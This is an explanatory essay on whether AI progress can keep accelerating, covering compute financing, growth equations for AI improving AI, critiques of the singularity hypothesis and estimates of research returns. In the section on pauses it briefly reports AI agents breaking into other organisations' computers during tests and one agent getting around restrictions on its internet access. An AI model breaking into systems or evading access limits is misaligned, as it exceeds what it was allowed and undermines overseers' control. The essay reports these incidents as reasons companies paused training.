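Debt lets companies build before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, most of them backed against default by Google or the chipmaker Broadcom. Investors charged 8.5 percent interest on a $4.5 billion loan for the chips that lacked Broadcom's backing, and 5.75 percent on a larger loan that had its backing and an earlier claim on repayment. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on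 compute.

That seems right for loans of this size, but the $7.1 trillion in the spending table would require about 140 such packages in one year. Lenders also expect to be repaid from future revenue, so debt only delays the need for customers. By October 2026, investors had started selling AI shares over this concern, and some had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

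### Efficiency in place of hardware

Better software can make up for some of the missing hardware. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued while spending stayed flat and chips improved by 30 percent a year, effective compute would still grow 3.5 × 1.3 = 4.6-fold a year, compared with 14-fold when compute itself quadruples. Horizons that now double every four months would double about every seven.

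Under Whitfill and colleagues' own assumptions, the doubling time would be 21 months, because algorithmic progress would slow along with the experiments that produce it. The difference between seven and 21 months comes entirely from different assumptions about whether researchers can keep finding better methods without more compute. This is hard to settle with past data, because compute and efficiency grew together throughout the period.

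Efficiency gains are easier to see in running models than in training them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These gains help revenue by making existing abilities cheap enough to sell widely, but they don't show that developers can reach new abilities without larger training runs.

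### Pauses by choice

Developers can also choose to slow down, much as air forces stopped buying faster aircraft that engineers could have built. In 2026 the two leading companies slowed down temporarily after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

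OpenAI's next pause, in September, had no fixed end. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

Short pauses barely affect a trend this steep. If all progress stopped for two weeks, horizons that double every four months would end up about 8 percent shorter than otherwise, then keep growing at the old rate. The companies also kept buying hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To slow AI as much as a lasting shortage of money would, a pause would have to last for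 years, or governments would have to impose it on all the leading developers.

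## Growth equations for AI that improves AI

Limits on spending and hardware matter most if AI progress keeps depending on growth in both. Proponents of an intelligence explosion reply that their forecast rests on a feedback loop, not a trend line, and that the loop could speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. This claim can be tested with the equations economists use to model research. The equations give the condition for an explosion, which Good's argument left out. They also show that AI progress could be several times faster for a while even if that condition isn't met.

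### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to build the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

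| Loop | Main delay in one turn | Chance that this loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new leading model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months, to produce a stock of new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90 percent if all three loops are running. Their percentages are judgments and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

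They expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect training data from their own researchers. Some software improvements, such as fine-tuning an existing model, also take far less than three months. Chip factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New manufacturing methods can take much longer. Ord says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest details on today's chips.

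On these estimates, the software loop is the fastest but the least likely to accelerate. An explosion that needs new factories is more probable, but people would have years more to react to it.

### From the research equation to a growth exponent

Many recent models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L the number of researchers, then A improves at the rate

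dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a team has to be four times as large to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the same team's percentage rate of progress falls to 71 percent of what it was.

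Better algorithms don't increase the number of human researchers. With a fixed staff, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. To maintain a steady growth rate, companies have to keep hiring.

AI researchers do multiply. An AI that needs half as much compute can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, where C is the compute available for research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

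dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, everything in front of A is a constant k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which requires λ to exceed β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find by a factor of 2^β. In this model, Good's explosion follows only if the first factor is larger.

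Many forecasters use the returns parameter r instead. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines it by steady growth: if research inputs grow at g percent a year, output grows at r × g percent. In Jones's equation, r = λ/β, so r and p cross 1 at the same point. They are related by

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

A forecaster who knows r can therefore tell whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. If r is 1.25, for example, p is 1.1 when β is 0.4 and 1.2 when β is 0.8.

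The derivation assumes that a 1 percent gain in efficiency is worth 1 percent more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues relax this by giving each link in the loop its own strength. Suppose β is 0.4, which makes the exponent on A 0.6 without AI labour. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.7 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability adds 0.5 percent to the pace of research, the loop adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the exponent. That brings it to 0.95, just under the threshold of 1. If the same gain in efficiency made AI a full 1 percent more capable, the exponent would be 1.1. They also point out that these strengths can change as AI improves, so growth might accelerate only for a while.

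### How much the exponent matters

If p is constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The next table gives the total time for several doublings if the first takes three months.

| Number of doublings | p = 1.1 | p = 1 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 5.8 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| 5 | 13 months | 15 months | 24 months |
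| 10 | 22 months | 30 months | 91 months |
| 20 | 34 months | 60 months | 68 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. At p = 1.1, in the first column, they take under two years. The tenth takes about seven weeks, and the formula reaches infinity after 45 months. At p = 0.7, in the last column, ten doublings take seven and a half years, and the tenth alone takes more than a year and a half. *AI 2027* assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, which has the same form with p at about 1.15.

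After two doublings, however, the first two columns differ by only six days. An AI company that measured its progress for half a year could not tell which column described its growth. Ord warns that the outcome is extremely sensitive near the threshold, while measurements of AI are rough.

The example also concerns efficiency, not intelligence. Ord calls this an efficiency or labour explosion, in which AI systems become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter, but acknowledges that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

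### A large burst from a weak loop

Feedback loops are common but rarely cause runaway growth. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production and invests $5 million in a process that is 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the investment takes over 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund a bigger one. Teachers also train other teachers, and better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, but neither loop gets out of control.

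The essay is right that a loop can return less than it consumes. But such a loop can still speed up AI research a lot, because replacing people with AI increases the workforce all at once. A technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, contains a calculation of this speedup.

According to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, an apparently machine-written blog post, the note set r at 0.7 and assumed no growth in compute, but still found 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation.

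A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose efficiency doubled once a year before automation, and AI researchers make progress five times faster at first. With β at 1 and r at 0.7, p is also 0.7, so each doubling then takes 23 percent longer than the last:

| Year after automation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, in years at the old pace | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

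The burst fades, and by the fifth year progress is slower than before automation. But in those five years, efficiency has doubled nine times instead of five. The fivefold jump is an assumption, and a smaller jump would give a smaller burst.

If compute keeps growing, the speed-up can last. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point and works out the size of the effect. Suppose r is 0.5. Doubling the research input from outside then brings half a doubling of efficiency, which acts as extra research labour and brings another quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The total is twice the first gain. In general, the loop multiplies progress by

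1 / (1 − r)

which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Davidson's quick best guess, which also counts faster growth in the number of researchers, is that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and compute for the other half, AI as a whole would advance about 2.1 times as fast. Slower growth in compute would reduce the pace that the loop multiplies.

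Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a more extreme case, in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much labour, with compute held fixed. Even so, the only outcome Forethought calls likely is an initial speed-up of more than threefold. It considers ten years of progress in one year plausible but unlikely, and thinks thirty years of progress in one year would probably need a major change of approach. In Jones's equation, 900 times the labour speeds up research 30-fold if λ is 0.5, but only threefold if λ is 0.16. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how well research divides among many workers.

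### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter turns

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers have to build and train a new system before it can help. Ord shows that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

He calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. Efficiency can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many turns fit into a finite period, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total. His theorem gives two conditions that are together sufficient: the generation times add up to a finite total, and the gains add up to an infinite one.

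The generation time has to shrink fast enough, not just approach zero, as the next table shows for loops whose first turn takes a year.

| Length of turn number n | Total for 10 turns | Total for a million turns | Total for all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 1 million years | Infinite |
| 1/n years | 2.9 years | 14.4 years | Infinite |
| 1/n² years | 1.55 years | 1.64 years | 1.64 years |
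| Half the previous turn | 2.0 years | 2 years | 2 years |

Larger gains per turn can't make up for turns that shorten too slowly. If the turns follow the second row, A stays finite at every date, even if each turn multiplies it by 2^A. If they follow the third row, A reaches infinity by a finite date even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to it.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions in 1985. As Ord retells it, AI researchers take over the work behind Moore's law and run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and the total comes to

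2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. But the example assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. Suppose manufacturing takes a fixed three months of each doubling, and only the other 21 months shrink. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5 months, a little over 8, and so on towards 3. After five years there have been six doublings, compared with two and a half at the original pace. After ten years there have been 26.

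Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but he expects those to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. If generation times have any lower limit above zero, there is no singularity, but growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord regards this as the default for an explosive loop. The standard equation can't describe this case, because whenever p is above 1 it reaches infinity in finite time.

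The distinction may not matter much to people living through the growth. Suppose A starts at 1 and each turn adds A². The values are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and the sixth turn brings the total to more than 10 trillion. If each turn takes three months, A reaches that total in 18 months without a singularity. Real limits would intervene long before then, but the fixed generation time alone would not make the growth manageable. Ord also notes that a one-time tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

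He suggests that an explosion might pass through several phases. Progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as automation shortens each round of improvement, and settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. It would then level off at some ceiling, so the explosion would be the steep part of an S-curve.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model based on ideas from epidemiology. He defines a reproduction number for improvements, which equals r in the simple growth equation. If the number is above 1, an extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however much research is done during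 each cycle.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money or compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that there is a runaway loop, which may at first look like ordinary progress. Companies can also together sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on improvements worth another 0.4 to the other, their combined number is 1.1. As research gets harder, the number can fall below 1 again, which ends the amplification.

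### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He rejects the hypothesis that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so a few years of rapid progress would not refute him. He distinguishes this hypothesis from weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

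One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that this decline in productivity comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face it too, and that even a mild decline becomes severe over many rounds of improvement.

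In the growth equation, that decline is β, and it prevents acceleration only if it exceeds λ. Thorstad's chip example favours acceleration. An 18-fold increase in effort, or about four doublings, sustained about 21 doublings of chip capacity, roughly five per doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues give the same ratio for computing power per dollar, but caution that it counts all spending, so the figure for research labour alone would be lower. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress could still have accelerated if the improved chips had been doing the research. Thorstad's argument is stronger if β rises as AI improves, which the equation can't represent because it treats β as constant.

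Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. For example, if a tenth of a program has to run step by step, extra cores can make the program at most ten times as fast. The manufacturing delay in Solomonoff's loop has the same effect. Bottlenecks are a good argument against infinite growth, and Ord's theorem strengthens it, but research that runs nearly ten times as fast would still be a drastic change. Physical limits, another of Thorstad's reasons, also guarantee a ceiling but don't show that it is close.

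He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in compute brought roughly linear gains. He asks defenders of the hypothesis for a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

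METR's time horizon, published a year later, is such a measure, although its growth also relied on exponentially growing compute. As with Elo ratings, whether gains look linear or exponential depends on the scale. The software loop doesn't need intelligence to grow in proportion to efficiency, because more efficient AI lets the same compute run more researchers, even if none of them is smarter. But Thorstad's point still counts against the conclusion proponents want to draw. Having a thousand times as many AI researchers is different from having one that is a thousand times as intelligent, and the equation gives no way to derive the second from the first.

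Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he finds the best-known philosophical arguments too weak to provide it. David Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to defend the claim that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, can't show that the relation holds through many rounds of self-improvement.

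Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. The critics therefore can't rule out a singularity by showing that the loop is too weak today, because it may become strong enough later.

Bostrom's 2014 model calculates how fast AI improves by dividing the effort that goes into improving it by the difficulty of improving it. He assumed that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that difficulty falls in the same proportion, so intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its square, or p = 2. To justify the falling difficulty, he assumed that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort rose about 18-fold. Under Jones's equation, p must be below 2, because λ is at most 1 and β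 is above zero. Bostrom's model therefore overstates how explosive the loop could be, but p could still be above 1 after a correction.

### Allen's complexity brake and Chollet's objection

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an earlier version of the argument from difficulty in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). Their "complexity brake" is the idea that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to go further. They argued that faster hardware would not help much, because human-level AI also needs software based on a deep understanding of cognition.

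Developers have since built highly capable AI without that understanding, by training large networks on data. This weakens Allen and Greaves's claim about how AI would have to develop. The brake could still apply to AI research itself, where it would take the form of a β that rises with progress. A loop could then start above the threshold and drop below it, which is also how amplification ends in Burtsev's model.

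The AI researcher François Chollet, in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), objected that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science, but in his view it advances at a roughly linear pace despite exponential growth in people and funding. This is good evidence that β is large. It is weaker evidence about λ and β together, because scientific discoveries don't proportionally increase the number of scientists, whereas gains in AI efficiency would do so for automated researchers.

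Chollet also argued that a better brain alone would not achieve much more, because people solve problems with the help of bodies, tools and a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. The growth equation can't be used to test this, because it assumes that extra AI labour is useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a related possibility, that AI improves rapidly at the narrow skills that make algorithms more efficient but not at the broader range of work the economy needs.

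## Estimates of the feedback's strength and of the room left

In the growth equations, the software loop accelerates by itself only if the returns parameter r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. Economists estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research behind it grew. Their estimates for software fall on both sides of 1. The dispute over whether researchers can make do without more compute could matter more than the spread in these estimates, because if they can't, even a high r would not produce an explosion.

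### Research effort in the wider economy

The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. The 18-fold rise in research effort in Thorstad's chip example comes from this paper and gives an r of about five. For the productivity of the whole US economy, meaning the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, the paper's figures give an r of about 0.32. That is well below the threshold, and it means that doubling research effort raised productivity by only a quarter.

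Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the US data and got a similar value, about 0.25. But they found that the data hardly support the model. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that they moved almost in step. The 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. By the usual statistical standard, they could not rule out that research effort had no influence on productivity.

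Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Critics cited by Erdil and colleagues object that other reasonable measures give different results, especially for Moore's law.

### Returns in five kinds of software

Software is closer to what an AI researcher would work on. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the chess program Stockfish and for four broader fields. These fields include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints.

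| Software | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

The range for Stockfish follows from its standard error of 0.15. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues got a doubling time of two years by combining Moore's law with another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

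Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single long-run rate of progress, so those results depend heavily on what they assumed before looking at the data. The simplest method, dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research effort, can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent, which suggests an r of 2.4, three times the more careful estimate. The figure of five for chips comes from the same kind of division, but it would stay above 1 even if it were three times too high.

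In the four broader fields, research effort is measured by the number of people who published papers on the subject. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people whose papers also involved deep learning. That group was tiny in 2012 and grew by almost 90 percent a year. A count of everyone working on computer vision would have grown more slowly and produced a higher r.

Leaving out compute has the opposite effect. Suppose the compute for vision experiments quadrupled every year and mattered as much as the researchers did. Research effort would have grown faster than the number of authors, and r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.9. If only the number of researchers grew and compute stayed fixed, r would be half that, about 0.45. The Stockfish estimate has a related problem, because it measures effort in tests, which use computer time.

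Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also studied past progress in AI algorithms in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues cite this report, along with Erdil and colleagues, for the finding that software progress would not accelerate if the number of researchers stayed fixed.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Estimates of r assume that AI researchers can make progress without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the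 company uses 2 percent more compute per employee.

The next table shows why σ matters so much. Its entries are the increases in total research effort when the number of researchers is multiplied and compute stays fixed, assuming that researchers and compute start out equally important.

| Researchers multiplied by | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
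| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because only part of research effort grows. When σ is below 1, researchers and compute are complements, and even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research effort only by a limited factor. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

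They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. If research depends on the total amount of compute, σ is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies used so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of their costs. One would expect this if compute can replace researchers.

But researchers may need experiments on models nearly as large as the best current ones, which become more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

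Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

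The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below their threshold of 1, although the data can't distinguish it from 1.

Much of the dispute is about how small an experiment can be and still show what will work in a large model. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. If their ability to extrapolate stays fixed, compute remains a bottleneck, because the small experiments must grow along with the leading models. AI researchers could ease the bottleneck if they kept getting better at extrapolating.

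Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Past inventions provide some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. A widely used estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well.

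Most inventions had little effect. Together, the tested changes made the small model 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the gain was less than 100 times.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to transformers. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. Transformers process many words in parallel, and their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. In the small experiments, transformers needed 8 to 29 times less compute than LSTMs, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together account for 88 percent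 of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

One invention can therefore look like years of exponential progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same recent refinement. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of the same scale grows by about 63 percent a year, only because developers use more compute, while their advantage over transformers without the refinement stays twofold. Someone who measured progress against LSTMs could report steady exponential growth even if researchers discovered nothing new in those years.

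If this is right, estimates of r that treat efficiency as independent of scale mistakenly attribute gains from compute to researchers. A future advance comparable to the transformer would also be hard to recognise in small experiments, because its advantage might appear only at larger scale. This favours Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research needs large experiments.

This evidence involves a long extrapolation, however, because the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models have. They also warn that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as carefully as transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reached a different conclusion. Its statistical analysis of published models found that changes in how performance scales with compute contributed very little. That analysis covers large models, but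 it can't isolate the effects of individual inventions as an experiment can.

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what scale-dependence would mean for the software loop. If A is algorithmic efficiency and T training compute, capability is

min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, to 1,000, adds nothing without more compute. An explosion on fixed hardware would then stop, even if the algorithms kept improving.

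They also reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger computers. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have a reason to look for methods that use it better, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how successful that search would be, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

### Fifteen percent per point

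Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the loop is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

For the return to research, which is the same quantity as r, they assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. For the last term, they compare index scores with training compute and find that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points in the formula's logarithmic units. They assume doubling efficiency adds as much as doubling compute.

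The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and the loop sustains itself if those points also double the research effort. This requires each one-point gain, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers have said that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. The engineers would have had to report roughly a tenfold gain to reach the threshold.

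The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. In a broader METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also comes from engineers assessing Claude Mythos Preview, while the calculation uses a different model's score.

An average can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first doubling of productivity took 12 of the 16 points and the second took four. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has probably been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

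The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for training at small scale, to tenfold, for all methods of improving a model. If research effort triples every year, they imply:

| Efficiency growth per year | 1.5× | 2.5× | 3× | 3.5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gain needed per point | 42% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 7% |

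With tenfold growth, an actual gain of 9 percent would be enough. That fits poorly with the steady rise of public models on the index since 2024, but the table shows that the conclusion depends on an input that researchers can't measure to within a factor of several. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and say that the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

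Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate that link without surveys. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the share they spend on running AI researchers indicates how much those researchers contribute. Older data suggest that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the same quality. Companies would therefore have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold. They don't publish this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without a starting level, this doesn't show how close the company is to the threshold.

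A gain of 9 percent per point gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, below the threshold of 1. Davidson's formula for a weak loop, 1/(1 − 0.56), implies that AI would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would, provided those inputs kept growing.

### Narrow and broad capability

The calibration treats AI capability as one quantity, but the feedback loop depends only on the skills that improve AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. These could accelerate while broader ones did not, for instance if AI became superhuman at optimising code but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work. An index of general capability might then miss the acceleration, while a benchmark of coding skill could exaggerate its effect on people outside AI development.

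AI may also be good at only part of AI research. If training requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, which end when the unimproved process becomes the bottleneck.

They cite a METR experiment that shows a similar pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors, whose labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, kept finding more. The result comes from one narrow task and a single run, and newer agents may get further before they stall.

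*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the work that only people can do. In this model, better technology both lets the same compute supply more AI labour and reduces the share of research tasks that AI can't perform. The tasks are complements, so extra AI labour on some of them can't fully make up for a shortage of people on the rest. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu examined.

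### How much room is left

Even a loop above the threshold ends when the possible improvements run out. Burtsev models this by making research harder as software approaches a limit, so that his reproduction number falls as the remaining room shrinks. In his simplest version, if AI's contribution to research stays equally strong, the number falls in direct proportion to the room left. A loop that starts at R stops accelerating once it has used up this share of the room:

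1 − 1/R

The room left is the number of times efficiency can still double. The table uses Burtsev's example setting for how quickly research gets harder and leaves out the time needed to develop each new system. It compares a low ceiling, 10 doublings away, with a high one at 40.

| Starting strength R | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the room used when acceleration ends | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
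| Top speed, relative to the start | 1.05× | 1.2× | 1.8× | 6× |
| Efficiency gain by then, low ceiling | 4× | 10× | 32× | 100× |
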